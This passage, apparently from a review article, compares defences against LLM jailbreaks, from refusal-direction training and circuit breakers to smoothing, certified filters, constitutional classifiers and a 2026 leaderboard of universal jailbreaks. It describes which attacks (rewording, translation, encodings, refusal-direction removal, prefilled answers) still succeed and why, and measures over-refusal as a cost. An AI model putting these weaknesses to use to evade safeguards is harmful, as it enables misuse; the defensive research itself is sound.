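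The range of requests used to define the refusal direction still seems to matter. Yu and colleagues give two prompts that got past a ReFAT-trained Llama 3 8B. The model answered one in Italian and the other in casual slang, whereas the harmless instructions used to define the direction were in standard English. They recommend using more varied instructions. Two prompts are weak evidence, but they fit what the coverage explanation predicts.

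Latent adversarial training was tested only on a published version of Llama 3 8B. The training reduced the success rate of optimised strings from 27.1% to 9.1% and that of repeated rewording from 29.9% to 20.7%. Removing the refusal direction still worked on 45.0% of requests after this training, compared with 10.4% after ReFAT.

Removing the direction is a fairly direct attack on ReFAT, but the other attacks were standard ones not designed to beat it. Independent evidence is also lacking. Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its reported results.

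### Several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong argue that if suppressing one direction is enough to stop a model from refusing, the model needs other ways to refuse that work without that direction. They call this design *fail-closed*, after safety systems that block access when a part breaks.

Their training runs in rounds. In each round, the program finds a direction that controls refusal in the current model, removes it along with all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without any of them. If q₁ to q_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the ones found so far, the activations a become

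a′ = a − (a · q₁)q₁ − … − (a · q_k)q_k.

The model can then refuse only by using something else in its activations. A second term in the loss keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model. After ten rounds, Coalson and Hong keep the version against which attacks succeed least often on a separate set of requests. Every round uses the same 5,000 harmful prompts, so the method doesn't widen the range of harmful prompts the model is trained on.

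In Llama 3 8B, adding each of three of the ten directions to the model's activations made it refuse more than 90% of harmless requests. Removing all ten at once raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. The researchers also trained a version in which each round removed only the newest direction. Removing all ten from that version raised the success rate to 97%, so its directions did not work as independent backups. The backups in the fail-closed model may include mechanisms that this kind of analysis can't find, because five of the ten directions were hardly active on harmful prompts.

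Coalson and Hong compared defences on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using six attacks. They reran three of the attacks, including optimised strings and repeated rewording, against every defended model. The defences include Qi and colleagues' training on answers that recover from a harmful opening, and DeepRefusal, which combines such openings with removal of the refusal direction. The table averages the results over the five models. Each forward pass counted in the last column has a matching backward pass.

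| Training | Attack success, all six attacks | Optimised strings | Repeated rewording | XSTest over-refusal | Forward passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 44.2% | 23.9% | 7.6% | – |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 11.1% | 17.3% | 12.1% | 41.2% | 1 |
| CAT | 4.5% | 6.0% | 17.7% | 53.6% | 11 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 2.0% | 9.3% | 38.8% | 11 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 6.3% | 10.9% | 40.4% | 1 |
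| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% | 2 |

Fail-closed training had the lowest overall attack success, but its small lead over latent adversarial training could be due to chance. Fail-closed training did much better against repeated rewording and refused far fewer harmless prompts. CAT worked well against optimised strings but poorly against rewording, which would be expected if small perturbations of the embeddings resemble a few odd tokens more than a reworded request.

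Some weaknesses remained. With up to 7,200 random character changes per request, attackers still succeeded on 14% of requests to the fail-closed Llama 2 7B and 12% to Gemma 2 2B, down from 98% and 82%. Reversing the word order worked on 21.5% of requests to Gemma 2 9B. Despite having more ways to refuse, Llama 3 8B continued a harmful answer more than 80% of the time when the researchers supplied the start of it.

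Rerunning an attack on a defended model is a harder test than replaying old prompts, but it is only partly adaptive. These attacks searched only for prompts that got a harmful answer. An attacker who knew how fail-closed training works could search for prompts that weaken all the refusal directions together.

### The same answer to plain and disguised requests

*Consistency training* extends a model's existing refusals to disguised versions of the same requests. The developer pairs a plain harmful request, which the model refuses, with a disguised version that it answers, and trains the model to treat both alike. The simplest way is to record the model's refusal of the plain request and train the model to give the same response to the disguised one.

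Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use the model's own answers instead. The model in training receives the disguised request and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model receives the plain request and gives a probability for each token of that answer. For every token, training reduces the difference

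log P_new(token | disguised request) − log P_old(token | plain request).

Suppose the model gives a probability of 50% to a token that begins a compliant answer. The frozen copy, which would have refused, gives the same token 0.1%. The difference in log probability is log 500, or about 6.2, so training strongly discourages that token. If both models give similar probabilities to a refusal, almost nothing changes. The method can only spread good behaviour that already exists, so it won't help with a request that the original model answers even when the request is worded plainly.

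The training set had 100 HarmBench requests, each with a disguised version from an earlier collection. Han and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 100 other requests with similar disguises. Before training, 32% to 38% of the disguised requests succeeded. Afterwards, none succeeded on the Qwen3 models and 1% did on gpt-oss-20b. Training the models to imitate recorded refusals worked almost as well, with 0%, 4% and 0% of the disguised requests succeeding.

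Adding a hundred disguised requests to the training data was enough to protect these models against new requests in the same kind of disguise. This is good evidence that filling a gap in coverage can help beyond the added examples. The test doesn't show whether the protection extends to other languages or to noise in the characters.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter attacker model against each defended model. The attacker succeeded on 97% of requests to the untreated models. On the two Qwen3 models, it succeeded on 0% and 1% after on-policy training, compared with 12% and 4% after imitation. The paper gives inconsistent figures for imitation. The abstract reports that imitation blocked 87% of these attacks on average, but the introduction reports that 87% succeeded, and the results section reports that only 5% did. The 5% figure fits the results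 for individual models. If it is correct, imitation was a much stronger defence than the introduction suggests, and the advantage of on-policy training was only a few percentage points.

On-policy training took about 16 hours for the three models, while imitation took about 20 minutes. Imitation left gpt-oss-20b with an accuracy below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, and made it refuse many more harmless requests. On-policy training preserved much more of the model's ability. However, all 100 jailbreak pairs were harmful, so the models got no direct practice in answering harmless requests with similar disguises. That could matter, because Claude v1.3 refused harmless role play.

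### Training on answers rather than requests

A disguised request may look harmless even when the answer to it is plainly harmful. The 2024 method *circuit breakers* therefore acts on the model's activations as it processes harmful answers. Training pushes these activations away from their original direction and keeps those for ordinary text unchanged. If the model fails to refuse and begins a harmful answer, its output should then become incoherent, so the training doesn't need to cover every kind of prompt.

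In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a method of this kind protected Llama 3.1 8B about as well as unlearning did, with much less over-refusal. But Yang, Chen and colleagues note in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (2025) that jailbreak prompts can make a model with circuit breakers produce random, repeated tokens. That protects against harm but is a poor reply to someone whose harmless request the model has mistaken for a harmful one. Circuit breakers were also among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues beat with adaptive attacks.

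Yang and colleagues also claim to prove that no method can completely remove harmful concepts from activations without erasing everything else, but the theorem is wrong as stated. If a model stored harmful concepts in one number and unrelated information in others, erasing that number would leave the rest intact. Real models mix concepts together, so removing the harmful ones may still damage others, but the proof doesn't establish that.

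*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) describes DeRTa, a method that teaches the model to refuse at any point in an answer. It uses 3,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In one part of the training, which resembles Qi and colleagues' remedy, the model learns to refuse after a harmful answer cut off at a random point. In the other, it learns to make the word "sorry" likely after every token of the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer gives it 200 chances to practise stopping. Neither part trains the model to produce the harmful tokens.

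Against Llama 3 70B, six attacks succeeded 70.6% of the time on average after ordinary safety training and 8.8% after DeRTa. DeRTa changes the answers but adds no new kinds of request, so this supports the rival explanation that refusals are too shallow. Disguising requests as computer code still worked 21.5% of the time, and repeated rewording 24.0%. Some attacks were optimised against the target model, but none was designed specifically to defeat DeRTa. Scores for mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness barely changed, although those tests don't measure over-refusal.

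*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI went further in training GPT-5 by changing what counts as a good answer. Earlier models learned to refuse or comply based mainly on the intent a request seemed to express. In one example, o3 gave detailed technical instructions about igniting fireworks material, but refused a slightly more suspiciously worded request for the same details.

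*Safe-completion* training scores the answer instead. One model rates its safety s from 0 to 1, another rates its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A detailed but dangerous answer with s = 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might be perfectly safe but have an h of 0.1, which gives a reward of 0.1. If the model explains the refusal and suggests a safe alternative, h and the reward might both rise to 0.6. The training therefore favours partial or general answers, whereas the old approach allowed only full compliance or refusal.

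Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller reasoning model that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. The safe-completion version gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe answers when it was openly malicious. Its safe answers to malicious requests were also more helpful, by an average of more than one point on a four-point scale. In a separate comparison, human reviewers judged 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the other version's in 30%.

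The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole improvement. In the controlled comparison, safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests about illegal acts.

These tests measured safety on ordinary user prompts, not under an adaptive attack. Judging the answer makes the reward less dependent on the user's wording, but the trained model still has to infer a safe answer from the prompt. Said and Sani later found that GPT-5.1 gave far fewer safe answers to requests in the past tense than in the present. If OpenAI trained that model in the same way, the method left it sensitive to small changes in wording.

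### Reducing over-refusal

Developers can often choose how much over-refusal to accept. In fail-closed training, a setting called λ controls how strongly training pushes the model to keep its original answers to harmless prompts. When Coalson and Hong set λ to zero on Gemma 2 2B, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, but the model complied with 40.8% of harmless prompts. With λ at 2, compliance rose to 94.5% and attack success to 1.8%. Raising λ made the model far more useful with a small loss of robustness, although that might not hold under a stronger attack.

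Published over-refusal rates may be too low when a method trains on prompts from the same collection as the test. Coalson and Hong used 200 of XSTest's harmless prompts for training and 50 for testing, while Yu and colleagues used 150 and 100. The training prompts were different from the test prompts but written in the same style. This could explain some of fail-closed training's advantage over methods that did not use those prompts. Even so, fail-closed training raised average over-refusal on XSTest from 7.6% to 20.4%. Coalson and Hong also report an average compliance rate of 88.5%, which looks better because it gives equal weight to a set of ordinary instructions that almost any model will follow.

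Teaching a model to think about harm before it answers can reduce over-refusal, even if the training data includes no harmless requests that look harmful. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 pretrained models on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. In one version, the harmful requests came with plain refusals. In the others, each refusal followed a short explanation of why the request was harmful, written by either GPT-4 or the model itself.

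With GPT-4's explanations, Llama 2 70B's over-refusal on XSTest fell from 36% to 4%, and the model still complied with no more than 1% of harmful requests. Explanations that a model wrote for itself were less effective and sometimes made it slightly less safe. Gemma 2 9B complied with 7% of one set of harmful requests after training on plain refusals, 10% with its own explanations and 3% with GPT-4's.

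The requests were the same in every version, so the plain refusals must have caused much of the over-refusal. A model that learns only to refuse can rely on alarming words, but to explain a refusal, it has to connect the request to a particular harm. Even without further training, asking existing chat models to reason before answering reduced over-refusal from 16% to 6% for Llama 2 7B and from 48% to 32% for Gemma 7B.

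Yang and colleagues use a similar idea against jailbreaks, training models to list the concepts in a request, check whether any are unsafe, and only then answer or refuse. They report that jailbreaks succeeded less often, whether or not they resembled those in training, and that the models still performed well on mathematics and programming. Si and colleagues tested safety only with plainly worded harmful requests, so their results show that explanations can reduce over-refusal, but not that explanations protect against changes in wording or an adaptive attack.

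## Trials of defences around the model

Some defences leave the model's refusal training unchanged. They run the model on several versions of a prompt, screen prompts and answers with a separate classifier, or add examples of refusals to the prompt. Several rely on safety examples that developers can make more varied, so their results are also evidence about how much coverage matters.

### Voting over altered copies

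The optimised strings that attackers add to harmful requests are fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) replaced a random 10% of the characters in strings that had worked on two open models, and the attack success rate fell below 1%.

Their defence exploits this by making N copies of the incoming prompt, randomly changing a share of the characters in each, and collecting the model's answer to every copy. A judge marks each answer as harmful or not, and the defence returns one of the answers from the majority. It makes changes throughout the prompt because there is no way to know in advance whether the prompt contains an attack or where.

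Without the defence, optimised strings succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about 52% of those to Llama 2. Two copies with 10% of their characters replaced cut these rates to 13.9% and 3.1%, and eight or more copies brought both below 1%. The defence was less effective against repeated rewording, only halving the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

This difference suggests that optimised strings are not just prompts that landed in a large region the safety data left uncovered. If a few random changes restore the refusal, the string must have occupied a small pocket among prompts that the model refuses. A gap in coverage, such as a language missing from the safety data, should be much wider. A translated request with a few misspellings is still in the same language, so most copies would get the same harmful answer and the vote would not change the outcome.

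A vote should also help against occasional failures. Hughes and colleagues' successful prompts had a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer when resubmitted. If each of five copies independently had that chance, most would answer harmfully about 6% of the time.

The extra copies multiply the computation required, and the noise makes the model less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by returning the model's answer to the original prompt unless every copy got a harmful answer. They report that this variant was about as robust, but the rule as written can't explain that result, because the program would return the answer to the unaltered attack whenever the copies resisted it.

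Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which did no better than the ordinary one. They could not compute a gradient through the defence's vote, so they optimised the attack strings against a stand-in for the defence. An attacker who reworded the request instead would not need a gradient.

### What the guarantees cover

The vote comes with a formula for its chance of success. Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. Let a be the probability that this happens in one copy. For an odd number of copies N, the chance that most of them defeat the attack is

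sum over t from (N + 1)/2 to N of C(N, t) aᵗ(1 − a)^(N − t),

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

If a 20-character prompt ends with a 10-character attack string and a defence replaces two random characters in each copy, 45 of the 190 possible pairs miss the string. When one change is enough to break the attack (k = 1), the attack fails on a copy with a probability of 145/190, or 76%, and a majority vote of five copies defeats it 91% of the time. When breaking it takes two changes (k = 2), both must land in the string. That happens in 24% of copies, and the vote succeeds only 9% of the time. With more copies, the vote's success rate approaches 100% for k = 1 and zero for k = 2.

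The defender can't know k for an unseen attack, and the formula assumes the judge never makes a mistake. In the experiments, heavy noise often led the model to reply that the question was a jumble of words, and some judges count that reply as a successful jailbreak. Even if the 91% figure is correct, it applies only to a single submission. An attacker who submits the same prompt ten times, with a fresh vote each time, has about a 61% chance of getting through at least once.

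*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) drops the sharp threshold and allows an attack to keep working after k changes with a probability of up to ε. In the example with k = 1, an ε of 10% lowers the guaranteed success of the vote from 91% to 82%. This assumption is more believable, but the defender has to estimate ε from known attacks, and a new attack may survive the changes more often.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attack behaves. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The program runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful.

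Suppose that the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker adds a string s of at most d tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions has lost exactly the tokens in s, so it is P itself, and the filter flags it whatever s contains. For any set of harmful requests, the detection rate under this attack is therefore at least the filter's rate on the plain requests. Kumar and colleagues measured the rate on plain requests at 92% on AdvBench with Llama 2 as the filter. A small classifier trained for the purpose reached 100% on 120 AdvBench requests that it had not seen.

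The same proof covers tokens inserted elsewhere in the prompt, but the program must then try many more deletions. For a prompt of 20 tokens, removing up to six from the end takes six extra checks, while removing any six or fewer takes about 60,000. The small classifier took 28 seconds on average to check a harmless prompt for six scattered tokens. Each extra check can also raise a false alarm. The small classifier still passed at least 98% of harmless prompts, probably because its training data included fragments of harmless prompts.

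None of this protects against a paraphrase. Deleting words from a reworded request doesn't restore the original, so the program can only run its filter on the rewording and pieces of it. The certificate covers only requests the filter catches, so it doesn't cover requests in Hausa or in the past tense if the filter misses them.

Allowing for more changes wouldn't solve the problem. Replacing three letters turns "bomb" into "lamp", so a filter guaranteed to block a question about building a bomb after any three characters are replaced would also have to block the same question about a lamp. A paraphrase may change dozens of characters, and a certificate that covered this many changes would also cover a great many harmless questions. Counting tokens instead of characters has the same problem.

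One alternative is to reword the prompt in several ways that keep its meaning, then take a vote over the model's responses. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that this gave a better balance of robustness and usefulness than the other defences it tested, across three models and three attacks. A plainer rewording may bring an odd request closer to those the model refuses. But a robustness certificate is hard to define because nobody can list every way to reword a request.

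Two works from 2026 extend the theory without removing this limit. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) separates a prompt's structure from the N tokens that carry its meaning, keeps a random k of those tokens in each copy, and classifies the copies. If an attacker has edited r of the N tokens, the chance that a copy contains none of the edits is C(N − r, k)/C(N, k). With 20 tokens and two edits, this is 55% for copies that keep five tokens and 5% for copies that keep 15. Shorter copies give a stronger guarantee but less information to the classifier. The method is called certified semantic smoothing, but its certificate depends on the number of edited tokens, so it does not cover a thorough paraphrase.

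*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents an analysis that applies to any smoothing defence, so developers can use it to compare them. The paper's own method adds a step that repairs the disrupted copies of the prompt, and the paper reports that this method succeeds against both established and adaptive attacks.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

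A developer can work directly on a filter's coverage. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for the narrow subject of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The developers start with a constitution, written rules that sort content into harmful and harmless kinds. The version for chemical weapons classes acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining the properties of household chemicals as harmless. A model without safety training writes requests for each kind of content, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers remove accidental refusals and make more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them, putting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. Another program writes new attacks based on descriptions of known techniques. One classifier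 trained on this material screens prompts, and a second scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway.

The classifiers were less robust without the rules for harmless content, presumably because the developers then had to set a more lenient threshold to keep false alarms down.

Sharma and colleagues also varied the classifiers' training data. At a fixed rate of false alarms, the classifiers generally caught more attacks when the data included more kinds of transformation, and they improved substantially with more examples. This supports the claim that wider coverage helps, at least for a classifier. In preliminary experiments, the team had also fine-tuned the model itself on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from text to code.

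To test a prototype defence, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all of a set of dangerous questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives, but nine described one that did so for more than six. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a public service.

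The most successful reports relied mainly on two strategies. Participants reworded the dangerous questions to look innocent, or drew out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues think that many of these answers scored much higher than their usefulness justified, and that the participants had mostly exploited the grading. They may be right, but no certificate covers rewording.

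On a sample of the participants' prompts, the success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and about 14% for one with it, so safety training alone stopped very few of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Adding the prompt classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers are low because many prompts had drifted so far from the original question that even a model that didn't refuse gave no useful answer.

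A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless content. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Of these jailbreaks, 5,681 used attacks or transformations missing from the training data. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The computation required rose by 23.7%.

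Participants in a public trial in February 2025 found ways through this version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that accompanies the paper, reports that 339 participants got past at least one of eight questions, with an estimated 3,700 hours of effort. For five days nobody got past all eight. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. Their most successful methods included encodings, role play and substituted words. The classifiers' training data had included transformed prompts and known jailbreak styles, so training on a type of attack does not cover every version of it.

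### What the 2026 successor changed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced the remaining weaknesses to classifiers that examined too little of the exchange at once. Some attackers scattered a request through a long, harmless-looking prompt and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in substitute terms that a classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the prompt. Such attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers might find versions that reduce capability less.

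The main remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The existing prompt classifier worked well in this role without any new kind of training example, so some of the earlier failures came from missing context rather than missing data.

This classifier required a lot of computation, so the researchers added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a second. In the final system, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that the protected model has already computed. During a month of real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The probe and a separate classifier shared fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers did, so combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. The researchers trained the probe on about a quarter of the available examples, and adding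 more did not help.

Paid testers attacked each version. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
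| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost savings are clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the last one about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through.

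Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The paid testers also found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside that programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

All these results concern one family of subjects. Writing rules and generating examples for every kind of harm would be much more work, and many harms have no boundary as clear as a list of restricted chemicals. Classifiers can also learn misleading shortcuts from gaps in their own training data, as some guard models did when they treated refusal wording as a sign of safety.

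### Repairing the defence after an attack

A developer who can't cover every attack in advance may be able to respond once one appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few observed examples such a response needs. They used six types of attack, including encodings, conversations that escalate gradually and requests hidden inside other tasks. For each type, they gave a language model one or more successful prompts and had it write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then used the imitations to update the defence in five ways.

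Fine-tuning a guard model worked best. With one observed example of each attack, it cut the attacks' success rates by 99.6% for new prompts of the same types and by 93.6% for altered versions, averaged over three protected models. A set of text patterns written by a language model also did well on the original attacks, cutting their success rate more than 15-fold from a single example, but its performance dropped much more on the altered versions.

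Peng and colleagues also varied the number of imitations. The average success rate of the original and altered attacks against the fine-tuned guard model fell from 12% with no imitations to about 1.3% with 1,000 for each type of attack. They kept the training set the same size by repeating prompts, so the improvement came from variety and not from extra training. Few experiments separate the effects of variety and extra training so clearly. The result supports the coverage explanation, although the imitations were used to train a guard model and not the model that refuses.

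It is less clear how well the repairs work against attacks unlike the observed ones. The altered attacks were close variants of those, using, for example, a different encoding or a longer run of examples. One added translated and misspelled words to repeated rewording, but another of the six attacks already used such words, so the guard model may have seen the change in training. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether repairs based on five types of attack protected against the sixth.

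The approach also depends on noticing an attack soon after it succeeds. Peng and colleagues point out that this is inadequate where a single answer could do great damage. The approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges, which gives the developer time to respond.

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that requires no retraining. A program stores harmful requests paired with safe answers, starting with 50,000 plain requests. When someone reports a new attack, the developer adds examples of it. For each incoming prompt, the program finds the most similar stored requests, usually four, and places them and their safe answers before the prompt as examples for the model to follow.

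Chen and colleagues compared this with a fixed safety reminder and with a fixed set of refusal examples. They had added 100 examples of each attack to the store. The table gives success rates averaged over three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed reminder | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
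| Request hidden in another task | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Asking the model to relax its rules | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |

Showing the model more than two retrieved examples made little difference. Averaged over the last two attacks, the success rate was 55.9% without a defence, 18.5% with two examples, 17.6% with three and 16.2% with four. The store also needed few examples of a new attack. For these two attacks, the program almost always retrieved the right kind of example when the store held 8 to 16 of them among as many as 50,000 others.

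Whether the examples matched the attack mattered much more. When the researchers showed the models refusals of requests hidden in other tasks, the attack that asks a model to relax its rules still succeeded 42.5% of the time, slightly more often than when the models saw generic refusals. This is consistent with each type of attack needing its own examples, though the examples here only guided the models for one answer and did not change their weights.

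The store of plain requests also helped against attacks it had no examples of, some more than others. The success rate fell from 34.9% to 2.5% for ready-made optimised strings, but only from 33.3% to 15.9% for repeated rewording.

Retrieval nearly doubled the memory needed, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, and increased the time for a set of test questions from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. Scores for programming, mathematics and general knowledge changed little on average. Chen and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which a model seems especially likely to refuse when it has just read four refusals of similar-looking requests.

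## Tests of deployed systems

Most trials so far have tested either refusal training or an added defence on its own. Companies that offer a model to the public usually combine several defences. A harmful request may have to get past a filter on prompts, the model's refusal training and a filter on answers, and the company can suspend an account that keeps sending such requests. Outside testers usually see only whether a harmful answer comes back, so their results are good evidence of what an attacker can obtain from current systems but weaker evidence about why refusals fail.

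### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) and Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI). It used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and the rest were more general but openly harmful.

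FAR.AI sent the same 1,500 jailbreaks to each model through its developer's API. The jailbreaks combined techniques from a collection of 67, most of them adapted from published research and public forums. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. None of the jailbreaks changed in response to a model's answers. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. To save money, the testers tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and then on 24, and used all 72 only if it had worked on at least half the requests in each round.

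The conditions were nearly the same for all four models. In the first round, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level, while the other two ran at a high level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference can't explain why the first two did better. The limits on answer length also differed, but fewer than 0.1% of answers may have been cut short.

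| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are the amount FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For cyberattacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24 for Grok.

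A real attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and can stop after finding it. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly

cost ≈ price per attempt × jailbreaks tried before one succeeds × attempts per jailbreak.

In this estimate, the attacker tries each jailbreak on eight requests and, only if it works on at least four, tests it on about 100. The calculation also corrects for near-duplicate jailbreaks. In the domains where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, the estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, so whether Gemini broke for under $300 depends on how the cost is measured. An attacker who skipped the eight-request test would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The ranking stayed the same whichever settings FAR.AI chose. All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they include only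 the price of using the models.

For the two stronger models, the random search alone can't rule out that some 300,000 combinations are universal jailbreaks. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, and if 0.3% of them were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still include none about 5% of the time. The expert's failure on these models is more informative, because 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal on Grok. The minimum for these models, about $14,200, is the same wherever FAR.AI found nothing, including for biology on Grok and Gemini. It reflects the size of the search, so it can't show which of these defences is stronger.

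The automated judge may have missed some successful jailbreaks. On 600 answers labelled by people, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and would not count as universal. In biology, the judge missed a third of the harmful answers, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average. The finding that no model broke in biology is therefore less reassuring. Jailbreaks could still reach the threshold, though, since FAR.AI found ten universal ones for biology on Grok 4.3, the previous version. Missed answers probably don't explain the results for Claude and GPT, because people checked 100 randomly chosen answers each from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks.

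### Separating the filters from the model

FAR.AI also recorded how often the API blocked plain requests before the model wrote anything. The table averages the two kinds of request. "Broken" means FAR.AI found at least one universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

| Subject of the requests | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39%, broken | 1%, broken | 100% | 1% |
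| Biological | 82% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%, broken | 0%, broken | 100% | 11% |
| Explosives | 0%, broken | 0%, broken | 100% | 8% |
| Cyberattacks | 0%, broken | 0%, broken | 100% | 88% |

The API blocked every plain request before Claude Fable 5 could answer, so these tests don't measure how well Anthropic trained it to refuse them. On Gemini and Grok, biology was the only domain where the API blocked most plain requests, and the only one where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The filters are a more likely reason for this than better refusal training in biology. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry or explosives, even though the API blocked few plain requests in those domains. This may be due to the model's refusal training, or to a filter that checks its answers or reacts to the form of a jailbreak.

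Grok and Gemini probably did not fail because their safety data lacked harmful topics. When asked to classify the requests, both models labelled all but one as harmful or refused to classify them. Given each of the 360 plain requests ten times, Grok answered only 15 at least once, and Gemini answered one. The jailbreaks therefore succeeded by changing how the requests were presented, as the coverage explanation predicts. The competing-objectives explanation predicts the same result, because many of the techniques, such as invented personas and false authority, give the model a reason to comply.

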